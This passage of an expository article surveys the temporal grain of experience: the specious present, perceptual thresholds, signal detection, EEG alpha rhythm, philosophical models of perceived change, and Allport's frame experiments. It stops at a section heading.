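# The temporal grain of experience: evidence from the specious present, perceptual cycles and postdiction

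## What temporal grain means and how it is measured

The temporal grain of experience is the smallest difference in time that affects what someone experiences. Speech, music and movement seem continuous, but the brain needs tens to hundreds of milliseconds to combine what reaches the senses. Experimental psychologists, including Exner and Wundt, began measuring the limits of time perception in the second half of the nineteenth century. Around the same time, philosophers were asking how anyone can perceive change at all. These two lines of work have never been fully connected. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes today's research on time perception as fragmented, with no agreed framework for relating its measurements to questions about consciousness.

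Part of the trouble is that "grain" covers several quantities that people easily run together. A short melody is enough to pull them apart.

### Four quantities in one melody

Suppose a pianist plays four quick notes within a second, and a listener hears them as a phrase.

*Resolution* is the smallest gap the listener would notice. If two of the notes began one millisecond apart, they would seem to begin together.

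*Integration* is the length of time over which the brain combines input into one percept. A note has a pitch only because hearing combines many vibrations of the string, and nobody hears the vibrations one by one. Vision also combines input over time. When a green disk replaces a red one quickly enough, people see a single yellow disk, an effect that Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016), in *Time Slices*, call feature fusion.

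*Delay* is the time between an event and the experience of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Specious Present* gives a range of 60 to 500 ms, depending on the person, the stimulus, the sense and the task. For vision, White (2020), in *The perceived present*, estimates that the earliest percept people can report occurs about 130 to 150 ms after the stimulus. Some products of perception take much longer. For example, brain responses begin to distinguish a friend's face from a stranger's only at around 250 ms.

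*Span* is how much time the listener experiences together. When the fourth note sounds, the first may still seem part of what is happening now, unlike a note from a minute ago.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. A television channel that transmits a football match five seconds late has a long delay but loses no detail of the play. In an example from Herzog and colleagues, a digital watch counts the vibrations of a quartz crystal with great precision but changes its display only once a minute. Human hearing resolves gaps of a few milliseconds, but a sound takes many times longer than that to reach experience.

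Temporal resolution and the duration of a percept are independent, so one cannot be inferred from the other. People see two disks as simultaneous when the disks appear within about 40 ms of each other. Herzog and colleagues argue that this experiment measures the resolution of the processing and leaves open how long a percept lasts. They therefore reject some researchers' conclusion that a percept must last at least 40 ms.

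Resolution itself has more than one meaning. The auditory system registers differences of microseconds between a sound's arrival at the two ears, as White notes, but the listener hears the sound's direction rather than one sound after another. Those microseconds count under the definition given at the start, because they change what the listener experiences, but not under any test that requires hearing two sounds. "Temporal grain" is therefore best used as a label for the whole subject, with more exact terms for particular claims.

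### The specious present

The span is usually called the *specious present*, a term from *The Alternative*, a book published in 1882 under the name E. R. Clay. Clay used it for the short stretch of recent past that people take to be present, as opposed to the strict present, which is only the boundary between past and future. All the notes in a bar of a song seem to the listener to fall within the specious present, and so do all the positions of a meteor crossing the sky. Clay was the pseudonym of Robert Kelly, an amateur philosopher and Irish immigrant to the United States who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness*, built up a cigar company and turned to philosophy after retiring early.

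The phrase "specious present" survived because William James quoted it. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James wrote that the present we experience is "no knife-edge, but a saddle-back", with a breadth of its own. He held that we feel a short interval as a whole and pick out its ends afterwards, rather than feeling one end, then the other, and inferring the time between.

James also estimated its length, at a dozen seconds or less. The figure came from Dietze, who found that people could take in at most forty strokes of sound as a group and recognise the group when it was repeated. At 0.3 seconds a stroke, such a group lasts 12 seconds. But recognising a group may show only how much a person can hold in memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests clapping three times, about a second apart, and asking yourself at the third clap whether you are still directly aware of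 the first. Most later philosophers who offer a number give a much lower one. Strawson suggests around 300 ms, Dainton half a second or less, and Lockwood a second to a second and a half. James's upper limit is forty times Strawson's estimate, which suggests that they were not measuring the same thing.

*The Alternative Father of the Specious Present* points out that the term "specious present" is used both to describe how things seem, namely that some interval always seems present, and to help explain how we can experience one thing following another. A theorist could accept the description but reject the explanation. The three main philosophical models of perceived change differ in how they explain this experience of succession.

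### The time of an experience and the time it represents

If a doctor touches a patient's toe and forehead at the same moment, the signal from the toe reaches the brain later because it has further to travel. The patient could still feel the two touches as simultaneous if the brain held back the forehead signal until the toe signal arrived. In *Time and the Observer* (1992), Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that this would be poor engineering, since urgent signals from the forehead would always have to wait in case one came from the toe. They also think the delay is unnecessary, and use a story about letters to explain why.

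British and American negotiators signed a peace treaty in Belgium at the end of 1814. Fifteen days later, before the news had crossed the Atlantic, the two sides fought the Battle of New Orleans. Dennett and Kinsbourne imagine a British commander in Calcutta who hears of the battle on day 35 and of the treaty on day 40. The letters are dated, so the commander can work out the true order of events, however late or out of order the letters arrive. Relying on the order of arrival would wrongly put the battle first.

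The time at which the brain represents an event (the *time of representing*) can differ from the time at which it represents the event as happening (the *time represented*), just as the day a letter arrives can differ from the date written on it. A brain event with the content "A came before B" has its own time of occurrence, and the brain need not register A before B. Similarly, the English phrase "B after A" mentions B first but places A earlier. The same distinction applies to duration on Herzog and colleagues' proposal, in which a 50 ms flash need not produce an experience that lasts 50 ms, only one with the content "this lasted 50 ms".

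Dennett and Kinsbourne compare the brain to a film editor who slides a soundtrack along the pictures until the two match. They do not assume that neurons record when each event happened. Just as an editor can finish a later scene before an earlier one, the brain could process events in a different order from the one it represents.

The philosopher D. H. Mellor had denied that this could hold for order. A perception of a square need not be square, but he argued that to see one event precede another, a person must first see the one and then the other. Dennett and Kinsbourne grant part of this. Some circuit has to respond to which signal actually arrived first, otherwise nobody could tell a spot moving left from a spot moving right, and the result must be ready in time to guide action. Once a circuit has made the discrimination, though, the brain can pass the result on in any order. That seems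 right, but it shows only that the order in which people perceive events *can* differ from the order they perceive the events as having. Experiments have to establish how often this happens. The most direct evidence comes from postdiction, in which a later stimulus changes how people perceive or report an earlier one.

### The standard tasks and their thresholds

Most measurements of resolution come from three simple tasks.

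In *two-flash fusion*, a person sees two brief flashes in the same place and says whether there was one flash or two. *Aperiodic EEG Predicts Variability of Visual Temporal Processing* describes a typical version. Fifty people looked at the centre of a screen while two flashes of 10 ms each appeared to one side. The gap between the flashes took one of seven values from 10 to 70 ms, each used 50 times. People answer "two" more often as the gap grows, and researchers commonly define the *fusion threshold* as the gap at which half the answers are "two". A related measure, critical flicker frequency, is the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady.

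In a *simultaneity judgement*, two stimuli appear in different places or reach different senses, and the person says whether they came at the same time. In a *temporal order judgement*, the person says which came first. Arstila, Georgescu and colleagues (2020), in *Event timing in human vision*, gave both tasks to the same 34 students, changing only the instructions. The students saw two bars, left and right or above and below, whose onsets differed by up to 100 ms. The usual simultaneity threshold is the onset difference at which people answer "simultaneous" half the time. The usual order threshold is the difference at which they are right 75 per cent of the time, since guessing gives 50 per cent.

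Comparing studies can be confusing because some report the gap from the end of one stimulus to the start of the next, while others report the time between the two onsets. For 10 ms flashes, a 20 ms gap means the onsets are 30 ms apart.

The table lists typical values from the two papers alongside those from a recent review, *Perceiving temporal structure within and between the senses* (Di Stefano and Spence, 2025).

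| Sense | Two stimuli told apart (Herzog and colleagues) | Simultaneity threshold (Arstila and colleagues) | Smallest gap for separate stimuli (Di Stefano and Spence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 1–3 ms (clicks) | 2–3 ms (clicks to opposite ears) | 2 ms (clicks), 6–17 ms (tones) |
| Touch | about 10 ms | about 20–30 ms | 10 ms |
| Vision | about 25 ms | 50–60 ms | 50–100 ms |

Hearing has the finest temporal resolution and vision the coarsest in every column of the table. This ranking is not new. James reports Exner's finding that people could hear two clicks as separate at about 2 ms but needed 44 ms to see two sparks as separate. The exact value for vision is much less certain. It ranges from 25 to 100 ms in the table, while *Temporal mechanisms of multimodal binding* (2009) gives a value as low as 15 ms, with 5 ms for hearing and 75 ms when one stimulus is a sound and the other a light.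 White surveyed thresholds within single senses and found values from under 1 ms to over 100 ms, with no obvious peak. Any single figure for the temporal resolution of human perception therefore applies only to a particular task.

Herzog and colleagues put the threshold for judging which of two stimuli came first at 20 to 50 ms, with little variation between the senses. Practice lowers it. Arstila and colleagues cite about 20 ms for trained listeners and up to 60 ms for untrained ones. These thresholds make sense for hearing, because people can notice that two clicks differ in time at gaps much too short for them to tell which came first. For vision they seem paradoxical, because a person might be able to name the earlier of two lights 40 ms apart, yet still call lights 50 ms apart simultaneous half the time.

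Side cues are part of the answer. Two lights in quick succession can look like one light moving, and the direction of motion reveals which came first. Arstila and colleagues faded their bars in over five screen frames to prevent this. They also found that age, sex, the position of the bars and other factors affected the two judgements differently, and concluded that the two abilities are partly independent. Dennett and Kinsbourne cite a stranger, related result from Efron. People can easily distinguish A-then-B from B-then-A at gaps far too short for them to say which order they were given, so they perceive a difference between the pairs, but not as a difference in order.

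The rest of the answer lies in how people decide what to say.

### Sensitivity and response criterion

A person who answers "two flashes" may have seen two, or may just tend to say "two" when in doubt. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgements, separates *sensitivity* (how well the person can tell one flash from two) from the *response criterion* (how much evidence the person needs before answering "two").

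Take three imaginary observers. Each sees 100 trials with two flashes 30 ms apart and 100 trials with a single flash.

| Observer | Says "two" when there were two | Says "two" when there was one | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 50 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| B | 50 | 16 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| C | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |

d′ is the first proportion's position on the bell curve minus the second's, with positions measured in standard deviations from the middle (84 per cent is about +1, 50 per cent is 0, and 16 per cent is about −1). It is about 1 for both A (1 − 0) and B (0 − (−1)), so the two are equally sensitive. The criterion c is the average of the two positions with its sign reversed. A negative c means a readiness to say "two", and a positive c means caution.

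An experimenter who looked only at the double-flash trials would wrongly conclude that A's vision is far better than B's and equal to C's. A design with two flashes on every trial has the same weakness, because it has no single-flash trials on which an observer could mistakenly report two. The simultaneity threshold also has this weakness, because a cautious person, who wants clear evidence before denying that two lights came together, will have a high threshold however good their vision is. Caution affects order judgements less, because neither answer is the safe one, and this helps to explain how an order threshold can be lower than a simultaneity threshold.

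Even a clean measure of sensitivity does not by itself show what a person experienced. When a second stimulus masks a brief first one, people say they saw only the second. Yet when asked to guess whether there were two, they do much better than chance, so their brains kept the information. We cannot tell from either the report or the guess whether they experienced the first stimulus and immediately forgot it, or never experienced it.

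### EEG and the question of neural timing

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records small, changing voltages between electrodes on the scalp. These voltages come mainly from the summed currents of large numbers of neurons that are active together in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. EEG can track changes from one millisecond to the next, but it locates their source only roughly and cannot pick out single cells.

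Much of the research on temporal grain uses EEG to measure the alpha rhythm, a fluctuation of about 7 to 13 cycles per second that is strongest over the visual areas at the back of the head. Its rate, the *individual alpha frequency*, differs slightly from person to person. In *Individual alpha frequency predicts the sensitivity of time perception*, Morrow, Wilson and colleagues (2026) measured it by recording people for two minutes with their eyes closed. They then broke the recording into its component frequencies and took the strongest one between 7 and 14 cycles per second at four electrodes at the back of the head.

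At 10 cycles per second, one cycle lasts 100 ms, which is the same order of magnitude as several of the windows above, so the rhythm might set their length. If each cycle gathered input into one percept, a person with a rhythm of 12 cycles per second would have windows of about 83 ms, and a person with a rhythm of 8 would have windows of 125 ms. *No Evidence That Resting‐State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism*, despite its title, describes several studies that offer some support for this idea, in which people with faster rhythms could separate two flashes at shorter gaps.

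We can ask whether the timing of neural processes determines the temporal windows that experimenters find in humans, and whether experience has the same windows. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the other. A rhythm could limit how finely the visual system sorts its input, while experience forms later and on a slower schedule. Durgin (2002), in *The Time Of Consciousness And Vice Versa*, suggests that the grain of consciousness may be far coarser than that of the processes behind our finest discriminations.

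## Three models of how change is experienced

A pianist plays two notes, A and then B, a quarter of a second apart. A listener hears both notes and also hears B follow A. Hearing B follow A is hard to explain because, as James wrote, "a succession of feelings, in and of itself, is not a feeling of succession." If one person heard only A and another heard only B, an experience of A would have come before an experience of B, but neither person would have heard B follow A.

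One person can hear both notes without hearing one follow the other. Someone who hears A at breakfast and B at supper knows that B came later, but doesn't hear it come later. The British philosopher C. D. Broad made a similar contrast in 1923 between seeing the second hand of a watch moving and noticing that the hour hand has moved. Brain damage can take away the ability to see motion and leave much of the ability to notice that something has moved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient, L.M., to whom tea looked frozen as she poured it. She left crowded rooms because "people were suddenly here or there but I have not seen them moving".

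The puzzle arises because it also seems obvious that we perceive only what is present, and A is over by the time B sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) sorts the proposed solutions into three models.

| Model | How long each experience lasts | How much time it presents | Why the listener is aware that B followed A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinematic | An instant, or nearly | An instant, or nearly | Hearing B comes with a memory of A, or with a sense of change |
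| Retentional | An instant, or a very short time | A stretch that includes both notes | One brief experience has the content "A, then B" |
| Extensional | As long as the stretch it presents | A stretch that includes both notes | Hearing A and hearing B are parts of one longer experience |

### The cinematic model

Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, accepted that we can sense only the present moment. One sound cannot follow another within a single moment, so strictly speaking a listener never hears sound B follow sound A, but hears B while remembering A. Reid admitted that this contradicts the way everyone talks.

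The model also has trouble explaining how we experience the hands of a watch. If awareness of change is always perception plus memory, the second hand and the hour hand should seem to move in the same way, only at different speeds. Hoerl notes in *Temporal experience and the philosophy of perception* that one defender of the model, Gilbert Plumer, accepted this consequence and denied any real difference between the two cases, which few others have been willing to do.

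Philippe Chuard, a present-day defender of this view, agrees with Reid that we do not experience succession but tries to explain why we seem to. Chuard holds that a long stretch of experience is just a series of very short ones, whose properties and relations completely fix the properties of the whole. On his account, the series seems smooth because the changes from one experience to the next are gradual and any gaps are too short to notice. Hoerl objects that a person must already be aware of the series *as* a series to find it smooth, so the account assumes the awareness of succession it was meant to explain. The comparison with cinema does not help either, because the audience does not experience the still frames as still.

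In a newer version of the model, a single snapshot can represent motion. After staring at a waterfall, people who look at the bank see it drift upwards, yet no part of it seems to change position. Robin Le Poidevin suggests that one mechanism in the brain registers motion and another compares positions, and that only the first signals a change in this illusion. Prosser (2017), in *Rethinking the Specious Present*, adds that an object can have a speed at an instant, even though that speed depends on where the object is at other times. A speedometer reading, similarly, gives the speed at a single moment. An experience could therefore have the content "this is moving left, quickly" without covering any stretch of time.

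The step from A to B is harder for this theory to explain, because an abrupt change has no speed. For vision, Prosser proposes that early processing registers the abruptness and draws attention to the place where it occurred, and a short-term memory store then allows a comparison with what was there before. The viewer has an experience with a content like "a change has just occurred here". This fits the finding that people miss large changes in a scene when a flicker hides the moment of change. Similarly, the listener would hear B with a sense that something had just changed.

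In *Temporal experiences without the specious present*, Arstila (2017) goes further and leaves out short-term memory. On this view, separate automatic mechanisms produce the impressions of motion, change, succession and causation, and each impression can occur without any experience of things being different at different times. The evidence is good for motion, and also for change, since people sometimes sense that a display has changed without seeing what changed. The evidence for succession is weaker. Arstila cites listeners who can tell that two clicks are not simultaneous even when the gap is too short for them to say which came first. But noticing that two clicks differ in time may not amount to hearing one follow the other, and Arstila knew of no experiment that had tested this directly.

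Critics also argue that the waterfall illusion separates motion from change of position without showing that an experience of motion could fit into an instant. The bank seems to stay in place *while* it drifts, and staying in place takes time.

### The retentional model

Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, thought that each moment of consciousness has three components. When sound B follows sound A, the listener has a *primal impression* of B, a *retention* of A as just past, and a *protention*, an expectation of what comes next. Retention differs from ordinary memory because the listener is still aware of A and does not have to recall it.

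Barry Dainton, an extensional theorist, objects that this names the missing ingredient without explaining it. Many later retentional theorists reply by distinguishing the time at which an experience occurs from the time it represents. If perceptual experiences represent the world, one brief experience can have the content "A, then B".

Theorists have developed the idea in different ways. Rick Grush compares the brain to an engineering system that estimates an object's whole recent path, not just its current position, and revises the estimate as new signals arrive. Michael Tye argues that a whole period of wakefulness is a single experience, so there are no separate experiences to join together. He also holds that the contents of experience are ready for use in reasoning, but critics doubt that a whole day's contents are. Geoffrey Lee defends *atomism*, on which an experience takes a short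 time to occur but has no shorter experiences as parts. In Lee's version, the listener perceives both A and B, and A does not seem past or remembered when B sounds.

In 1923, Broad held that each momentary act of awareness takes in a stretch of events. He later abandoned this view for a theory that Prosser classes as retentional.

### The extensional model

In 1897 the psychologist William Stern attacked the "dogma" that people can grasp things together only if they are in the mind simultaneously. The extensional model rejects this assumption. If a listener hears sound A and then sound B, the two hearings are parts of one experience that lasts as long as both, so nothing of A has to remain in awareness while B sounds.

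John Foster and Dainton developed this into a theory of the whole stream of consciousness. Dainton calls the relation between the parts *co-consciousness*, meaning that the person experiences them together. It joins the sight of the pianist's hand to the sound of the note at one moment, and Dainton holds that it can also join A to B across time. Ian Phillips emphasizes a different claim, that stretches of experience are more basic than instants, so what someone experiences at an instant depends on the stretch it belongs to.

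If the basic unit is the experience of A-then-B, what the listener undergoes during A seems to depend on a note the pianist has not yet played. *Experience and Time* objects to this dependence. Phillips accepts a dependence of this kind and uses it to explain postdiction. The objection is most serious for anyone who thinks that a person's brain state during A already settles what the person is experiencing.

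### Whether the notes must be experienced at one moment

The traditional argument for the retentional model is that to hear note B follow note A, a listener must experience the two together, which means at one time, so a single moment of awareness must take in both. Philosophers call this conclusion the *principle of simultaneous awareness*.

Stern rejected the second step. He argued that the listener has to grasp the notes as a whole, but that the parts of a whole need not be simultaneous. Phillips also rejects the principle in *Perceiving Temporal Properties*, and blames it for making the experience of time look so puzzling.

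The principle does not by itself explain the sense of succession. If a listener were simply aware of notes A and B at the same moment, they would hear a chord. Retentional theorists must add that the experience represents A as earlier, and this addition provides most of the explanation.

Extensional theorists face a similar problem with co-consciousness across time. Prosser finds this relation mysterious and cannot distinguish it from holding the earlier note, A, in short-term memory. It is also symmetrical. If A is co-conscious with B, then B is co-conscious with A, so the relation cannot explain why the listener hears A then B rather than B then A. Dainton therefore adds that each note has a built-in direction of flow. The philosopher Dan Zahavi replies that if Dainton may treat co-consciousness as basic, Husserl may do the same with retention. That seems fair, since each side relies on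 one unexplained relation and objects to the other's.

Hoerl's *A Succession of Feelings, in and of Itself* distinguishes three arguments based on James's slogan. Opponents of the extensional model often use two of them, one about unity and one about causation, so agreeing with James does not by itself commit anyone to the principle.

### Whether experience mirrors the timing of events

Phillips argues for the extensional model from two premises. The first is that experience cannot systematically mislead people about its own nature. The second is that the only way to tell by reflection how one's experience is ordered in time is to attend to how the events seem to be ordered. So if sound A seems to come before sound B, the hearing of A must come before the hearing of B. Philosophers call this match between the timing of an experience and the timing it presents *mirroring*.

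Tye objects that sentences need not follow the order of the events they describe, and asks why experiences should be different. Phillips answers that time is a special case, because an experience of time is itself in time, whereas an experience of red is not itself red. This is true, but it shows only that experiences have some timing, not that their timing matches what they present. The second premise also raises a problem for the first, because if attending to the notes is the only way to find out the order of one's experiences, nobody can use reflection to check whether that order matches the order of the notes.

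Phillips's mirroring claim concerns how events *seem* to be timed, so illusions do not easily refute it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a flash of 1 ms can produce a visual experience lasting 100 to 400 ms. Phillips could accept this if the flash also seems to last that long. Order across the senses may be a harder case. Gerardo Viera argues that mirroring may hold within a single sense over less than a second but fails between senses, where experimenters can make a button press and a flash seem to occur in reverse order. According to the encyclopedia, however, an extensional theorist can accept such failures at short timescales. The extensional model would then survive without strict mirroring, but Phillips's argument for the model would be lost.

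### The trace-integration argument

Lee's *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience* (2014) argues that mirroring may be plausible on reflection but conflicts with the way the brain represents time. Applied to the two notes, the central argument is that the brain can use the fact that B followed A only if information about A lasts until B arrives. The brain must then combine the two traces, and the combined state exists at one time, after both notes. If the experience of succession is that combined state, it does not consist of a hearing of A followed by a hearing of B.

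Almost everyone accepts the first step. One reply is that the brain may not always combine traces in this way. In some models of timing, the changing pattern of neural activity itself indicates how much time has passed, much as spreading ripples show how long ago a pebble hit the water. If an experience corresponds to such a process, it too could extend through time.

As a second reply, extensional theorists can accept that the brain combines the traces but deny that the combined state is the experience. Prosser points out that they also need a trace of A to survive, because otherwise the listener could not report the succession afterwards. They can treat the combined state as the start of a judgement about an experience that has already happened. Lee therefore needs a further premise about *which* neural events are the experience, since the facts about traces do not settle this.

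### Repeated notes and the joining of the stream

Adding a third note, C, creates a problem for Broad's early theory if one specious present can hold only two notes. If every momentary act takes in roughly the last half second, many successive acts take in B. The listener should then hear B over and over, or hear it as present for much longer than it lasts, but nobody does.

Foster and Dainton use an idea from Bertrand Russell to explain why a sound that belongs to two successive experiences is heard only once. If one experience consists of hearing sounds A and B, and the next consists of hearing B and C, the two experiences overlap, and the hearing of B is the same part of both. James compared such a structure to men carrying a log. Two men carry it, a third takes hold as the first lets go, then a fourth replaces the second, and the log never drops. The overlap also explains why a whole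 day does not form one specious present, since A can be experienced together with B, and B with C, without A necessarily being experienced together with C.

On the retentional model, experiences cannot share parts in this way because they are brief and separate. Husserl would answer that B never seems to sound again because it appears first as present and then as more and more past. Lee cannot say this, since every note in one of his atoms seems equally perceived. But he could reply that two experiences can represent one note without making it seem like two, just as two letters, like those in the treaty story, can describe one battle.

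Timothy Sprigge proposed another option, in which specious presents follow one another in separate blocks without overlapping. This removes the repetition, but the listener no longer experiences some of the melody's transitions. If one block contains A and B and the next begins with C, the listener hears B follow A but never hears C follow B.

### Two arguments against the specious present

The retentional and extensional models both include a specious present, and Arstila has argued against both at once. The first argument rests on experiments by the psychologist Vincent Di Lollo. People had to find the one empty position in a grid of 25, with dots filling the other 24. In the version Arstila discusses, 12 of the dots appeared first, for 10 to 200 ms. After a 10 ms blank, the other 12 appeared for 10 ms.

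People made almost no errors when the first group of dots lasted 80 ms or less, but they did much worse when it lasted longer. At 120 ms, almost 80 per cent of the positions they wrongly chose as empty had held a dot from the first group. Di Lollo proposes that a stimulus starts a process that keeps it perceptually available for about 100 ms from its onset. On this account, a dot shown for longer than that disappears from perception as soon as it goes off. Arstila argues that a specious present should include the first group for some time after it ends, however long it was shown.

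The result counts against a specious present that works like a sharp image of the last half second, but it is less damaging to other versions. The task requires people to combine two patterns precisely, and a retention of the first pattern as *past* might be too vague for that. An extensional theorist can say that people experienced the two patterns one after the other but didn't remember the first well enough to combine them.

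Arstila (2023) raises a different objection in *Explanation in theories of the specious present*. Even if a specious present contains both notes, that does not explain why the listener hears one follow the other. Two sounds from different places, 50 ms apart, usually seem successive, but a sound and a flash with the same gap often seem simultaneous. Both pairs would fit easily into any proposed specious present, so something else must make the difference. Arstila suggests that it is a specialised perceptual process.

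If that process works on the contents of the specious present, it can start only after the listener has experienced B, and Arstila estimates that motion processing of this sort takes at least 50 ms. The listener would then hear A, then B, and sense the succession a moment later, which does not match anyone's experience.

The argument about containment succeeds, since being in the same specious present cannot be enough for an experience of succession. The argument about delay is weaker, because the brain could process both notes unconsciously and produce the experience of the notes and their succession together. Arstila replies that the specious present would then no longer explain how we experience succession, which was the main reason for believing in it. But it might still correctly describe the experience. A retentional theorist could also accept the delay and deny that the listener would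 notice it, because a late experience need not represent succession as happening late.

### How long the specious present lasts

Other estimates fall between Strawson's 0.3 seconds and James's 12. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours the work of Vittorio Benussi, an early twentieth-century psychologist whose estimate was 0.75 seconds. Unlike most experimenters, Benussi was trying to measure what interested philosophers, the longest stretch of change that people can take in as a whole. Others drew the same figure from work by Wundt's followers, but those experiments measured which intervals people estimate most accurately, and later attempts to replicate them failed. In a 1984 review, Paul Fraisse set the limit at about 5 seconds, while Ernst Pöppel put it at 2 to 3.

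Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Dainton's half second is roughly the gap at which one knock on a door stops seeming to follow directly on another. The figures of a few seconds come largely from tasks in which people reproduce durations or group beats into rhythms. An impression of causation fades at much shorter delays. When one moving shape hits another, people stop seeing the first as making the second move if the delay exceeds about 100 to 150 ms.

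Arstila concludes that no single length could account for all these limits. This is a good objection to the view that a specious present produces every experience of time by itself. It does not rule out an upper limit of, say, half a second, within which different perceptual processes have shorter limits. The figures are also in clock time, while the philosophical question is partly about how long the present *seems*, and nobody has a standard measure for that.

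### Whether the models are really distinct

Hoerl finds the boundaries between the models hard to draw. If a cinematic theorist adds a memory of A to the snapshot of B, the result looks like a retention. If the theorist instead says that a series of snapshots makes us aware of change because the series itself changes, the view looks like the extensional model. Hoerl thinks the real disagreement is about perception. Retentional theorists treat perception as representing the world, and a representation can be about the past. Extensional theorists would do better to treat it as direct contact with events, which has to last as long as the events do.

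*Consciousness Time and Memory* instead takes the disagreement to be about whether the way experience unfolds over time helps to explain our awareness of time. Many present-day retentional theorists believe that someone could have a retention of A without ever having experienced A. Husserl denied this, which puts him surprisingly close to the extensional theorists.

Prosser doubts that there is an issue, at least for abrupt changes like the step from A to B. All three models are compatible with the same account of how the brain takes in A, keeps a trace of it, combines the trace with B and produces a report. They differ only in which steps count as conscious experience and which as memory. Introspection cannot settle that, because all three predict the same introspective reports. Prosser compares the question to asking exactly when the BBC received a piece of news that reached its departments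 at different times.

This argument depends on the claim that introspection could in principle reveal every fact about experience. Lee has reason to reject that claim, because if experiences are neural states, then how long they last and what parts they have are facts about the brain, whether or not anyone can introspect them.

### What experiments could and could not decide

The models make some claims that experiments can test. If people were aware of change only by comparing a static percept with a memory, nobody should see motion without a change of position, and nobody should lose the perception of motion while their memory and perception of position remain intact. The waterfall illusion and the case of L.M. count against Reid's version for these reasons. Arstila's version predicts that people can sense a succession without experiencing what followed what, which experimenters could look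 for directly. Strict mirroring predicts that whenever A seems to come before B, the neural events underlying the experience of A come before those underlying the experience of B.

Evidence that perception works in frames would not by itself establish the cinematic model, despite its name. As Hoerl notes, snapshots could follow one another without gaps, and extended experiences could come in separate pulses. Postdiction does not clearly distinguish between the models either, because the brain might revise an experience it has already produced or wait before producing one.

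The hardest question to test is which neural events are the experience. In a thought experiment, a listener comes into existence just after sound A has ended, with a brain exactly like that of someone who has just heard it. Sound B then plays, and the listener reports hearing A and then B. Many retentional theorists would say the report correctly describes the listener's experience, while extensional theorists would say the listener heard only B. The spoken report and the brain recordings from B onwards would be the same whichever view is right.

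## Behavioural tests for perceptual frames

Whether perception works in frames is a separate question from which philosophical model of change is right, and experimenters can study it simply by showing people a moving display and asking what they see. Herzog and colleagues trace the idea of frames to the Abhidharma school of Buddhism in the third century BC, which held that perception is a series of separate moments. Elliott and Giersch (2016), in *What Happens in a Moment*, credit the nineteenth-century biologist Karl Ernst von Baer with proposing that the smallest unit of experienced time lasts 1/18 of a second, or about 55 ms, though the surviving records do not confirm this. Brecher measured nearly the same figure in 1932, finding that people needed about 55 ms to feel two touches as separate and 57 ms to see two lights as separate.

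The psychologist J. M. Stroud gave the idea its standard form in the 1950s. According to his *discrete-moment hypothesis*, perception divides time into consecutive, non-overlapping moments, or frames. Everything within a frame seems simultaneous, all information about order within it is lost, and people perceive change by comparing one frame with the next. Stroud estimated that a frame lasts about 100 ms, with a range of 50 to 200 ms.

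The main rival to perceptual frames is the *sliding-window hypothesis*, which Allport called the travelling moment. On this view, a window of fixed length slides smoothly along the input, and two events seem simultaneous whenever both fit inside it.

### What each hypothesis predicts for two flashes

Suppose frames last a time T and start at random relative to the stimuli. Two flashes separated by a gap t share a frame only if the first arrives at least t before the frame ends. The first flash is equally likely to arrive at any point in the frame, so for gaps shorter than T,

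P(same frame) = 1 − t/T.

If frames last 100 ms and the two flashes are 40 ms apart, the first flash has to arrive in the first 60 ms of a frame for both to fall within it, so they share a frame 60 per cent of the time. At a gap of 80 ms they share one only 20 per cent of the time, and at 100 ms or more they never do. A sliding window of 100 ms instead predicts a sharp change at 100 ms, with people always seeing the flashes as simultaneous at shorter gaps and never at longer ones.

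A measured threshold also implies a different duration under each of the two hypotheses. If people see two flashes 50 ms apart as simultaneous half the time, a frame must last 100 ms, but a sliding window only 50 ms.

The curve from a two-flash experiment cannot show whether perception uses frames or a sliding window. People's answers change gradually as the gap between the flashes grows, as frames predict, but a sliding window could produce the same curve if its length varied. Suppose the length were equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100 ms on each trial. The chance that both flashes fit inside the window would then be 1 − t/T, where t is the gap and T is 100 ms, which is exactly the chance that they fall within the same 100 ms frame.

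### Allport's moving line

Allport (1968) designed an experiment to distinguish between the two hypotheses. Madl, Baars and Franklin (2011) describe it in detail in *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle*. Twelve people watched a horizontal line jump upwards through 12 positions on a screen. The screen then stayed blank for as long as the line had taken to climb, and the cycle began again. Each person controlled the speed. At slow speeds they saw one line jumping, at higher speeds several lines moving together, and at the highest speeds all 12 lines at once, flickering but stationary. They had to find the cycle time at which the movement disappeared, once by speeding the display up and once by slowing it down.

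If frames last 100 ms, the movement should disappear at two cycle times. With a 100 ms cycle, every frame contains all 12 lines, so nothing appears to move. With a 200 ms cycle, the line climbs for 100 ms and the screen is blank for 100 ms, so full frames can alternate with empty ones, and again nothing appears to move. People adjusting the display until the movement disappears should therefore stop at 200 ms if they speed it up and at 100 ms if they slow it down. If perception uses a sliding window instead, they should stop at the same cycle time in both directions.

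People stopped at an average cycle time of 95.5 ms when speeding the line up and 81.4 ms when slowing it down, a ratio of about 1.2 rather than the 2 expected if perception came in frames. In a second version, the line climbed the whole screen and started again with no blank. Only one cycle time would be expected from frames in this version, because a 200 ms cycle would put six lines in one frame and the other six in the next. The difference was still about the same (86.2 ms against 70.7 ms), so it probably came from the procedure rather than from frames.

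This counts against Stroud, but discrete frames might still explain the result. Full and empty frames alternate only if the frames start in step with the line. If they start half a frame late, each contains six lines and the display still seems to move, so people speeding it up might pass 200 ms without noticing a change. Madl and colleagues suggest instead that frames are discrete but a percept can persist from one frame into the next. Their computer model stopped at the same cycle time in both directions, as a sliding window would. However, they had adjusted the model's timing to fit human data, so its success shows only that overlapping frames are compatible with Allport's result.

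### Wheels that turn backwards

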